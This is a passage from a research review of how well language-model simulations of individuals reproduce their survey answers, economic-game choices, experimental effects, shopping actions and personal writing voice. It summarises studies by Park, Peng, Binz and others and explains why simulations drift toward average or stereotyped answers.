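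In the public goods game, four people get $4 each and choose how much to put into a common pool. The researchers double the pool and divide it equally among the four, so each dollar contributed earns the group $2 but returns only 50 cents to the person who contributed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other player gets $2, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

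Participants who were generous in these games gave up part of a real bonus. They knew that one of the five games would determine the bonus but not which one, so they had a reason to take every game seriously. But the bonus was at most $10, so the games are weak evidence of how people behave when a month's pay is at stake.

### No better than a fixed guess

Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured error as the average gap between the predicted and actual choices. In the dictator game, an error of 0.28 would be $1.40 out of the $5. The last column of the table shows how well each kind of simulation distinguished more generous or cooperative people from others within a single game.

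| Prediction | Average error | Correlation across people, within a game |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 | – |
| Sample mean for everyone | 0.28 | – |
| Demographic simulation | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Survey answers | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Interview | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned open model, demographics | 0.25 | – |
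| Fine-tuned open model, interview and survey answers | 0.24 | – |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The differences among the five prompted simulations could be due to chance. A different fixed guess can have a lower error than the sample mean. In the prisoner's dilemma, where 64 percent of participants cooperated, predicting 0.64 for everyone gives an average error of 0.46, while predicting that everyone cooperates gives 0.36. In each game, the model fine-tuned on demographics gave all participants the same answer, yet its error of 0.25 was lower than any prompted simulation's.

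The prisoner's dilemma also shows that richer source data can make the average more realistic without improving individual predictions. Demographic simulations cooperated 98 percent of the time and had an error of 0.37. Interview simulations cooperated 75 percent of the time, which is much closer to what people did, but their error was 0.40. These figures imply that more than half of the simulations that defected represented people who had cooperated.

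The correlation across a person's five choices was lower with interviews and survey answers combined (0.45) than with demographics (0.56), but it mostly reflects differences between the games.

The first version of the study, in 2024, presented the simulations' results in the games more favorably. It reported a normalized correlation of 0.66 for the interview simulations, based on a raw correlation of 0.66 and a retest correlation of 0.99. It also reported no significant difference in average error between the kinds of simulation, but did not compare them with the sample mean. The revision reports a raw correlation of 0.51 for the GPT-4o simulations and a retest correlation of 0.90. With only five choices per person, such correlations depend heavily on how researchers handle people whose choices match perfectly or don't vary.

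With GPT-4o, interviews slightly reduced the average error, from 0.30 to 0.28. With only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower error than GPT-4o, at 0.27, but with interviews it did no better than GPT-4o. As with the survey questions, the newer model seems to have improved at predicting people in general.

### How rational are the simulations?

Park and colleagues attribute the poor results to hyper-rationality. To measure it, they worked out which choice would have earned a participant the most, given what the other participants did. That choice was to give nothing in the dictator game, return nothing in the trust game, contribute nothing to the public good and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. For the first player in the trust game, it was to send everything, because second players returned 47 percent of the tripled amount on average. The researchers then calculated how much closer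 the simulations' average choice was to this choice than the participants' average was, counted the difference as zero if the participants were closer, and averaged over the five games.

Simulations built from demographics had an excess of 0.042, and those built from both interviews and survey answers had an excess of 0.043. The participants' own second round exceeded their first by 0.013. Richer source data roughly halved the seven other distortions in the study but did not reduce this one.

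But the label "hyper-rationality" fits these results poorly. The combined simulations contributed 56 percent of their money to the public good, compared with 74 percent for people. Averaged over five games, that difference accounts for 0.036 of the 0.043. In the trust game, the same simulations sent 52 percent, compared with 68 percent for people, although sending more would have earned them more. All kinds of simulation cooperated more often than people in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays better.

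A simpler explanation is that the model has default choices and stays close to them. When the prompt contained no information about a person, Claude Opus 5.5 sent half the money in the trust game, contributed half to the public good and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding a person's source data moved the simulations away from the default in the prisoner's dilemma, but hardly at all in the other two games.

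Fine-tuning replaced these defaults with different ones. The model trained on interviews and surveys gave the same answer for nearly everyone and was too generous on average, sending 90 percent in the trust game and contributing 90 percent to the public good. Its hyper-rationality score was still 0.044. The trust game can account for that entire score, because sending more than people do counts as rational there, so the score can't distinguish a calculating player from an overly generous one.

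The 19 studies by Peng and colleagues provide better evidence of hyper-rationality. Unlike the people they were based on, the simulations answered questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, almost perfectly. The simulations also chose more answers that indicate good quantitative intuition than those people did, and were more likely to choose what to watch or read online to influence later recommendations. The instruction to allow for human limitations did not prevent this.

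The simulations also lacked some typical human inconsistencies. They showed neither the attraction effect, described earlier, nor the compromise effect, people's tendency to favor an option when it lies between two extremes. Someone who tested a product range on such simulations could miss why real customers choose the middle model.

### Exaggerated experimental effects

Park and colleagues used five published experiments to test how much a treatment changes people's behavior on average, randomly assigning each participant to one version of each experiment. In one, participants read about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and then chose which task to do next. Those who read that the switch was intentional more often chose a task about blame and punishment.

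The researchers measured effects with Cohen's *d*:

d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation within the groups

Demographic simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for simulations that used both interviews and survey answers. In one experiment, participants recalled either stepping into a conflict between friends or staying out of it. The effect on how beneficial they thought stepping in had been was 0.90 for people and 5.18 for the simulations that used both sources. People could draw on a real memory, while a simulation has to invent one unless the interview happens to include a suitable story.

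Simulated people differ too little from one another, which makes the denominator too small. For the combined simulations, this explains about 37 percent of the exaggeration on a logarithmic scale, and larger differences between the groups explain the rest. The most extreme case was an experiment on whether people in a weak bargaining position are more trusting. All 513 demographic simulations in one group gave the answer the researchers were counting, but only 1 of the 539 in the other group did.

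A researcher who used the effects in the interview simulations to plan a study would recruit far too few people. Those effects imply that 3 to 20 people per group would be enough, while the effects in the actual participants imply that the study would need 21 to 145. These ranges leave out one experiment that had almost no effect on the participants.

The simulations did better at predicting which effects would be larger. The combined simulations' effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the participants' effects, but with only five experiments, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The researchers had also chosen experiments whose effects should be detectable with 1,000 people or fewer, so the results are little guide to small effects. One experiment had almost no effect on people, yet three of the five kinds of simulation showed a statistically significant effect. Simulated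 reactions to the accuracy prompts in Peng and colleagues' news-sharing study were also exaggerated, at many times the size of people's reactions.

Fine-tuning on interviews and surveys brought the median factor down to 1.0, but the fine-tuned model doubled the effect in the nursing home experiment and eliminated another effect. It had also trained on other participants' answers in the same experiments, so its median is weak evidence of how it would do on a new experiment.

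### A model trained on ten million choices

If models trained mostly on text are poor at predicting choices, training them on choices might help. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Centaur*, describing 160 psychology experiments in words and fine-tuning a Llama model on the participants' choices. Peng and colleagues later tried this model as a basis for their simulations.

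Centaur predicts a person's next choice in an experiment. Its only source data about that person is their earlier choices in the same experiment, with no interview or profile. *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*, an otherwise critical paper by Bowers and colleagues, reports that Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues found that this advantage held for participants Centaur had not been trained on. It also held in experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure, and in some new subject areas.

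Predicting someone's next choice is easier than acting as that person would. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple gambling task. One of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After 50 rounds, the odds swap without warning. A program that predicts that the player will repeat their last choice is usually right, because players rarely switch. But if the program plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same option even after the odds swap.

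When Centaur played this task by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The Llama model without the extra training was worse at predicting the next choice but adapted more like the simulated reference learner. In a second task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialized model but did not show this pattern when it played. On a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, the specialized model was better at both predicting and playing, and Centaur made many more errors than people.

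Centaur has passed at least one such test. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a result from Binz and colleagues on a two-step gambling task, in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. When Centaur played the task itself, it reproduced participants' mix of these strategies across many runs. But this does not show that Centaur can play as a particular participant would.

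Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behavior without explaining cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be trained just as well on behavior that no human would show. This matters less for simulating a person, where accurate behavior is enough. Critics cited by *Science* (2025) say Centaur recalls more digits than people do and gives superhuman reaction times, which is more relevant here. If they are right, training on millions of human choices did not reliably teach it human limits.

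### Predicting what shoppers do next

Laboratory tasks are short and artificial, so records of everyday behavior provide a further test. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions by 3,526 people who had agreed to the data collection. At each step, a model received the current page and everything the shopper had done so far in the session, and had to predict the next action, such as clicking a particular link, searching or leaving the site.

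The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted shoppers' actions correctly 11.86 percent of the time. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on other sessions with invented explanations of why the shopper took each action, reached 17.26 percent. These figures aren't comparable with survey accuracy, because a shopping page offers far more possible actions than a survey question has answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

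Predicting whether a session would end in a purchase is a simpler task. Lu and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 percent and the fine-tuned model 34 percent. About 14 percent of all sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had a similar purchase rate and the score treats purchases as the outcome to detect, predicting a purchase every time would score about 24 percent, more than any of the prompted models.

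These models had no information about the shopper from outside the session, so the study can't show whether an interview with Denise would help predict that she reads the one-star reviews first. *OPeRA* (2025) provides data for that question by combining shopping records with a profile of each shopper and some of their explanations for what they did. But it covers only 51 people, which is few for learning why shoppers differ.

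Both shopping tasks also give the model the shopper's real actions up to that point, so an early wrong prediction does not affect later ones. An agent that buys things for Denise would have to continue from its own choices, including any mistakes, and Centaur performed worst when it had to do this.

### Why choices are harder to predict

Part of the problem is probably that self-reports contain too little of the necessary information. Peng and colleagues tested this by training a separate conventional machine-learning model for each of 106 outcomes, using the full records and answers of up to 650 participants. The average correlation between the models' predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The simulations, which were given no answers to the new questions, reached 0.23 at best. Most of these outcomes were not choices about money, but the games fit the same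 pattern. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the game choices themselves, adding interviews and surveys to the demographics reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.24. That test is less conclusive because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer may have failed to use information it was given.

People may also act differently from how they describe themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how those values affect behavior when money or reputation is involved. They cite research in which a chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity most among relatively selfish people. But the simulations gave too little in the trust and public goods games. They should have given too much if people generally overstated their generosity and the simulations reflected those claims. Individual people may still misdescribe themselves, and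 the model's tendency to choose the middle could hide widespread exaggeration.

The idea that models can't suppress their own competence is well supported for factual knowledge and has some support for reasoning and product choices. It does not explain the results of the economic games well, because the simulations often passed up money that a calculating player would have taken. Even where the idea applies, it mainly explains why simulated people as a group know too much or reason too well, not why the simulations distinguish so poorly between generous and stingy participants.

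A direct test would have the same people first say what they would do in each game and later play it for money. If simulations predicted the stated choices well and the real ones badly, the main problem would be the difference between what people say and what they do. If they predicted both badly, the problem would be the source data or how the model uses it. Park and colleagues propose adding either hypothetical questions about dividing money or records of observed behavior to the source data. They cite earlier work in which a model given a record of someone's everyday computer use could predict that person's later behavior.

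## Why do simulations fall back on the average person?

In the trust and public goods games, the simulations' choices stayed close to those the model made when it had no information about the person, even when it was given an interview or a long list of survey answers. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 19 new studies and explain it in Bayesian terms. The model's default prediction of how people answer a question acts as a prior, which the source data about Denise should update into a prediction about her. They think the update is too small, so the prediction stays close to what the model would predict for anyone.

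A simple formula captures the idea:

prediction = (1 − w) × default answer + w × answer suggested by the source data

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's default answer to a question is 5 out of 7 and Denise's record suggests 2. A weight of 0.8 gives a prediction of 2.6, and a weight of 0.2 gives 4.4.

Whether a low weight is a mistake depends on how much the record reveals about this question. If it reveals a lot, a prediction of 4.4 wastes information. If it reveals almost nothing, the 2 was a wild guess and staying near 5 is sensible. A builder can't tell which case applies from the 4.4 alone, but needs to know because better prompting or training might help in the first case, while only new source data can help in the second.

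### How far the source data moves the answers

The clearest sign that simulations fall back on the average person is variance compression, meaning that simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. This occurred on 154 of the 164 outcomes in the 19 studies and was statistically significant on 140 of those 154.

Peng and colleagues also found that simulations with a full record of a person's earlier answers gave answers closer to those of a generic simulation, given no information about the person, than to the person's own. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, their answers were on average 0.132 away from a demographic simulation's, 0.175 from the generic simulation's and 0.252 from the person's. On a seven-point scale, the last two distances are about one point and one and a half points.

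The comparison is a bit unfair because people are much less consistent than the model. When participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, their two answers differed by roughly 0.18 on the same kind of scale, so even a perfect copy of a person would have been about that far from the person's answers. But a perfect copy would also have been about 0.27 from the generic simulation, as the real people were. The actual simulations were closer to the generic answers than to the person's, so the problem is real, though somewhat smaller than the raw distances suggest.

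The small size of the update is only part of the explanation. The generic answers were 0.266 away from people's real answers. Adding the full record moved the answers by 0.175 but brought them only 0.014 closer to people's real answers. Some of that movement came from randomness in the model's output, but much of the rest must have been in a wrong direction. In terms of the formula, the answer suggested by the source data was often poor, and giving it more weight would not have helped.

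When a simulation falls back on its default, it gives an answer typical of the model, which can differ from what most people would say. Compared with the people they represented, the simulations in the 19 studies trusted others more, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, found targeted advertising less intrusive and were more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. Peng and colleagues suggest that such leanings may come from the training text, later training on human feedback or the instructions that companies give their models.

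### Stereotypes

The shortest of the three distances, 0.132, is to the demographic simulation. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stereotypes, relying on age, sex, party and similar traits and making little use of the hundreds of other answers. Some closeness is natural, because the full record includes the same 14 demographic traits. But the real people were about 0.25 away from the demographic simulation, nearly twice as far as their simulations were.

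Park and colleagues ran a similar test on the General Social Survey, counting how often a simulation gave the same answer as the person and how often it gave the same answer as the demographic simulation. Simulations built from a paragraph the person had written stereotyped heavily, matching the demographic simulation 75 percent of the time and the person 60 percent. Simulations built from an interview or survey answers alone still leaned slightly toward the stereotype, at 72 percent and 69 percent. Only simulations built from both sources matched the person more often (73 percent) than they matched the demographic simulation (69 percent).

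A simulation can also stereotype a person whose politics it has identified correctly. The interview simulations inferred party affiliation about as consistently as participants reported it themselves two weeks apart. But across 92 political and social questions, answers correlated with ideology at an average of 0.43 for the simulations, compared with 0.26 for real people. A simulation may correctly infer from what Denise says about taxes and church that she is a Republican, and then overestimate how many of her other opinions follow from that.

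### Who is simulated worst

A default answer matches some people better than others. In the 19 studies, simulations were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Because participants answered only once, the data can't show whether the other groups are harder to simulate or just answer less consistently.

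Park and colleagues could check this because their participants answered twice. With demographics alone, accuracy on the General Social Survey differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the gap to 2.7 points, while the consistency of people's own answers differed by 3.5. The income gap fell from 3.7 to 2.6 points, compared with 3.9 for people's own consistency. Predictions were worst for people without a high school diploma and those with household incomes under $10,000, who also changed their own answers most. The education result is shaky because only about 24 participants had no diploma. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

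The two studies' results conflict for political moderates, who were among the best-simulated people in the 19 studies but the worst-predicted ideological group for the interview simulations and the combined ones. The different questions and measures probably explain this. Someone who tends to give middling answers will be close to a middling prediction when the score is distance on a scale. But strong partisans are easier to predict when the score is exact agreement on questions about abortion or guns, because many of their answers follow from their ideology.

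People with unusual personalities are a harder case, since no demographic label identifies them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-statement personality questionnaire as that person. The models' answers were not consistently better than those they gave without the posts, or than answers drawn from the general distribution of scores. The models did better for people near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, the models' answers often stayed close to the middle, or were good at one end and bad at the other.

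Accuracy at only one end of a trait scale is weak evidence that a model can tell people apart. A model that describes nearly everyone as agreeable will be right about very agreeable people without having learned anything from their posts, and badly wrong about disagreeable ones. This is hard to see in the average error, because most people are near the middle of the scale.

Di Cursi and colleagues then removed the posts and told the models the person's actual trait scores. GPT-4 could turn these into matching questionnaire answers fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So it could at least partly answer as an unusually shy or anxious person, but had more trouble recognizing one from Facebook posts. Longer excerpts didn't reliably reduce the error. Two of the four models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are several generations old, and newer models may read such posts better.

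### A contrary result

Park and colleagues found that simulations gave generic answers less often when the source data was richer. To get the generic answers, they ran simulations for 200 participants with no personal information. Simulations given only demographics matched the generic answers 75 percent of the time and the participants' own answers 61 percent of the time, the same pattern that Peng and colleagues had found. Simulations given both interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64 percent of the time and the participants' own answers 73 percent of the time.

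When the combined simulations departed from the generic answer, they matched the person 67 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the demographic simulations. Even so, the best simulations gave the generic answer too often, matching it 64 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for participants' own second-round answers.

The team also measured eight ways a sample of simulated people can differ from the real sample. For each, the table shows how much of the gap between the demographic simulations and the participants closed when the simulations had interviews and survey answers.

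| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Participants | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
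| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Exaggeration of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median share of the gap closed was 53.5 percent. Interviews alone closed a median of 42 percent, and survey answers alone closed 40 percent. The demographic simulations had given the same answer for all 1,052 people on three of the questions behind these figures, including one about how happy they were.

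The shares depend on the model as well as the source data. GPT-4o's demographic simulations already had 94 percent of the human spread, so there was little compression for richer data to correct, and its combined simulations had slightly less spread, at 91 percent. GPT-4o is also much less consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, so some of the variety among its simulated people was due to chance. Across two runs of the interview simulations, GPT-4o repeated 79 percent of its answers and Claude Opus 5.5 repeated 96 percent.

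### Why the two studies differ

The two teams used different measures, models, source data and questions. The first three explain little of the difference.

Peng and colleagues emphasized the correlation across people on each question, which averaged 0.197. Park and colleagues mainly reported exact agreement, but they also calculated correlations across people on the General Social Survey. For the combined simulations, these averaged 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes-or-no questions. They are latent correlations, which estimate the relationship between the underlying opinions and are usually higher than ordinary correlations, but that can't explain a difference this large.

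A better model doesn't explain this either, because rich source data helped GPT-4o about as much as it helped Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-4o is also older than GPT-4.1, the model Peng and colleagues used.

Simulations built from survey answers alone were as accurate on the General Social Survey as those built from interviews, and they too matched the person more often than the generic answer, by about 3 points. So the 19 studies' reliance on questionnaires rather than interviews probably doesn't explain why their simulations fell back on the average person.

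The remaining factor is how closely the source data relates to the questions. Participants in the General Social Survey say whether abortion should be legal in each of seven situations. When a survey simulation predicts one of these answers, at least some of the others remain in its source data. Claude Opus 5.5 itself judged that a participant's other answers stated or implied 54.8 percent of the answers to be predicted. Nobody has made the same count for the 19 studies, but a record of personality tests and reasoning tasks surely implies much less about which sweater someone will choose.

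Results within each study show the same pattern. Park and colleagues used the same people, source data and model for the survey and the economic games. About 41 percent of the survey answers could be inferred from the interviews, but only 5.5 percent of the game choices could, and the simulations barely captured how people differed in the games. Ahn and colleagues found that one set of simulations captured far more about people's policy views than about their answers to unrelated questions.

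The simulations can also be compared with classifiers, conventional prediction models that learn from other participants' answers to the same question. On the General Social Survey, a classifier needed the answers of about 200 people to become as accurate as the survey simulations. In the 19 studies, Peng and colleagues found that matching the simulations' correlation took a similar number, about 180 people, but matching their accuracy took only 75. The classifiers did far better on the General Social Survey than in the 19 studies, which suggests that the survey's answers were easier to predict from the available data.

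Relatedness is therefore the best explanation, though no study has isolated it. Isolating it would require the same simulations to answer both sets of questions. Researchers could, for instance, give the General Social Survey to the Twin-2K-500 participants and predict their answers from their existing records. If the explanation is right, accuracy should rise on the questions related to those records and stay low on the others.

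### Missing information and unused information

Trained classifiers can also help determine whether a simulation lacks information about a person or fails to use it. If a classifier can predict Denise's answer from her record but the simulation can't, the record contained the information and the simulation failed to use it. If neither can predict her answer, the record may not contain the information.

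In the 19 studies, most of the necessary information seems to have been missing, since even classifiers trained on 650 people stayed below a correlation of 0.29. Ahn and colleagues got a similar result with ridge regression, a statistical method that combines many weak clues while limiting how much it relies on any one of them. The table below shows how much of people's deviations from the average answer each method explained.

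| Questions | Simulation | Ridge regression | Estimated stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 4.4% | 9.0% | about 61% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% | 61% |

The regression did two to three times as well as the simulations, so the records contained usable information that the simulations had missed. But in the 19 studies, the regression recovered fewer than 5 of the roughly 57 percentage points of stable variation in people's answers that the simulations left unexplained. A more flexible method might recover more, so the remaining 52 points don't prove that the records lack the information. Still, two quite different methods reached nearly the same limit, since a correlation of 0.29 corresponds to about 8 percent of the variance.

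Even the part that the regression recovered isn't simply information that the model ignored, because the regression learned from other participants how earlier answers relate to the new question. A prompted model has to guess this. Denise's record may show that she scores low on patience and high on thrift, but it doesn't show whether either makes people more likely to pay for a subscription.

Language models can also extract information that other methods miss. Park and colleagues converted each interview into numbers that summarize its meaning and trained a classifier on them. The classifier reached 61.6 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, no better than one that used five demographic traits. Simulations given the same interviews reached 69.4 percent, without seeing anyone's answers to the target questions.

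Missing information also explains some of the variance compression. A predictor that has to give one answer will give the most likely one, which reduces variety. Suppose 70 of 100 people with records much like Denise's would say yes to a question, and nothing in the records reveals which 70. Predicting yes for everyone is right 70 times but removes all the variety. The variety returns if the predictor picks 70 people at random for yes and predicts no for the rest, but then it is right only about 58 times.

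The trained classifiers show the same effect. On the General Social Survey, a classifier given demographics and other survey answers produced 85 percent of the human spread, close to the 87 percent for the combined simulations. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers while giving it only demographics, and it produced 71 percent of the human spread, compared with 70 percent for the ordinary demographic simulations. This suggests that any reasonable predictor with the same information would produce much of the compression seen in Claude Opus 5.5's simulations.

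However, the language model seems to add a good deal to the exaggerated links between answers. Correlations between questions were 1.45 times as strong as in real people in the classifier's predictions, 1.74 times as strong in the combined simulations and 2.83 times as strong in the demographic ones.

### Realistic variety without the right people

Fine-tuning had mixed results in the 19 studies. It seems an obvious way to weaken the default to the average person, because it changes the model itself instead of relying on a prompt to override the default. It raised GPT-4.1 from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread but cut the recovered person-by-item signal from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points.

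A rough calculation shows how both can happen. Some of the variance among simulated answers follows real differences between people, and the rest is unrelated to them. If we take the published figures at face value and set the variance of human answers to 1, the part that follows real differences fell slightly after fine-tuning, from about 0.017 to 0.015, while the unrelated part rose from 0.38 to 0.85. The fine-tuned simulations differed from one another nearly as much as real people do, but most of that variation didn't match the real differences between people.

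Ahn and colleagues made this comparison with the model's randomness turned off, so the extra variety didn't come from random word choice. The fine-tuned model must have reacted more strongly to differences between the prompts, including ones irrelevant to the answer. It had learned from the old questionnaires that people vary a lot, but apparently not what makes them vary on new questions.

Fine-tuning worked much better for Park and colleagues. It raised their open model's accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, and the model's answers varied 90 percent as much as people's did. The same training with only demographics reached 62.2 percent accuracy, so most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy beyond what the most common answers would achieve depended on information about the individual.

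The main difference is the training data. Park and colleagues' model was trained on about 840 other participants' interviews, survey answers, and answers to the test questions themselves. It could learn, for example, which remarks about work or church go with which views on premarital sex. The model in the 19 studies had to apply what it learned from old questions to new ones. The models trained on SocSci210, the collection of social science experiments, lost most of their advantage when they had to do the same.

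However, new questions can't be the whole explanation, because a fine-tuned model did badly even within Twin-2K-500. Toubia and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants, and Ahn and colleagues found that its recovered person-by-item signal on the other 1,557 fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points. The training was light and the set was small, and the questions came largely from experiments for which the source data contains little relevant information. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model also couldn't tell people apart in the economic games, where its source data was just as uninformative.

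## Does a simulation keep the person's voice and views in open conversation?

Almost all the tests so far asked for a number or a choice from a list. When Denise picks "too little" from the options on mass transit, her answer looks the same as that of anyone else who picks it. In an email or a chat, a simulation of her also has to word its answers as she would. A reply might have her short sentences and her jokes about the parts catalog but take a position she would never take, or it might state her exact opinion in the tidy paragraphs of the default assistant.

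Software or a reader can judge whether a simulation keeps a person's voice by comparing the new text with samples of the person's writing. Judging whether it keeps their views requires someone who knows what the person thinks about the question, usually the person themselves, a close friend or an expert on their published work.

### The Dennett experiment

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser ran an early test in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the extensive published work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones, and 425 participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

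The 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly picked out his answer from the machine's 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and the researchers had expected 80. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who had to pick out the answer of a real philosopher, were close to chance.

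The experts' 51 percent accuracy makes the imitation look somewhat better than it was, because each question included four machine answers alongside Dennett's. The experts chose each machine answer about 12 percent of the time on average, so they chose Dennett's answer roughly four times as often as a typical machine answer. If that ratio held in a choice between Dennett's answer and a single machine answer, the experts would have been right about 81 percent of the time.

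An expert could reject an answer for its wording or for its content, so the score mixes voice and views. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that some of the machine's answers were in Dennett's style but did not express his views. This happened even though Dennett's decades of published opinions provided far more source data than most people could. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and the test used single answers with no follow-up questions, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

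### Imitating ordinary writers

Most people have written much less than Dennett, and a model won't have learned their style in training. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 everyday authors. Each model received five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, and wrote its own version of that text. Software trained to tell whether two texts have the same author compared the model's version with the original. Four of the models also wrote versions from the summary alone.

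| Kind of text | Judged to be by the same author, with five samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

As the last column shows, a model given no samples of a journalist's writing still passed as that journalist more than nine times out of ten, presumably because the summary supplied the content and news articles have a standard form. A high score therefore does not necessarily show that a model learned the person's style from the samples. For the models tested both ways, the samples added only 2 to 4 points on news and about 11 on emails. On blogs, where people write more freely, the samples helped by a similar amount, but most of the imitations still failed.

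Ten writing samples were hardly better than two. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text made the imitation worse, lowering the pass rate for emails from 95 to 81 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that such samples show too little of the author's range. If so, a system that retrieves only the passages closest to a question may find Denise's opinion but lose some of her voice.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, a newer study by Gupta and Ishihara (2026), tested models without a summary to help them. For each of 100 reviewers, the researchers gave six models available in January 2026 three of that person's product reviews, about 2,100 words in all. The models then had to review a kind of product that the samples did not cover. The reviewers should have been fairly easy to imitate, because the researchers had selected people whose style varied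 little between reviews.

For five of the six models, at most 2.5 percent of the texts were close enough in style to count as the reviewer's own. On average, each of these models' texts were further from the reviewer's writing than two different reviewers' texts typically are from each other. The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 32.5 percent, but largely by copying. Around 700 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples under each of two prompts, one of which told it not to copy. There were 58 exact matches between the reviewers' own reviews.

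Each model also kept a recognizable style while imitating other people. Software that attributed each text to one of the six models or to human writers was right about 87 percent of the time. It relied heavily on small habits such as contractions, so Denise's customers might not notice the difference. Models released since January may do better.

Human judges can be more generous. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared passages in the style of published authors without knowing whether a model or a writer with graduate training had written them. College-educated readers found prompted models about as faithful to the author's style as the trained writers. After fine-tuning on an author's complete works, the models reached expert level. But the study compared the models with other imitators, not with the authors themselves, so it doesn't show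 whether a reader who knows an author well would be fooled.

### Friends and strangers

A private person's friends can judge both voice and views to some extent. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five simulations based on a small open model. The volunteer and the simulations answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions and preferences. Seven friends and five strangers who had read only a basic profile then ranked the answers by how likely they were to come from the volunteer.

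The friends ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any simulation's, but the strangers significantly preferred one of the simulations to the real person. The strangers could judge only whether an answer sounded like something a person with that profile might write. So a simulation of Denise that impresses people who have never met her has passed a much easier test than the one it was built for.

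The study also separated voice from views. Fine-tuning on the messages helped most with small talk, and retrieving old messages helped most with opinions. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer preferred big ones for the variety of people. The model that had only been fine-tuned replied in the casual tone of a text message but gave no opinion, saying that both had their appeal and asking the question back. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval or a memory system worked best overall, though the study tested only one volunteer and one small model.

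In live conversation, a simulation also has to respond to whatever the other person writes. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) report in *IMPersona* that participants in blind chats mistook fine-tuned models with a memory system for the real person 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the best prompted model.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had people chat with a real person and an impersonator at the same time. In the first version, all three players were human and knew one another. The questioners identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, statistically no better than chance. The team then built a simulation of one of the paper's authors from an autobiography, a personality test, a description of his writing style and an archive of 434,085 messages sent and received. His friends and colleagues chose him over the simulation in 13 of 20 rounds.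 In 7 of another 10 rounds, they chose the simulation over a friend imitating him.

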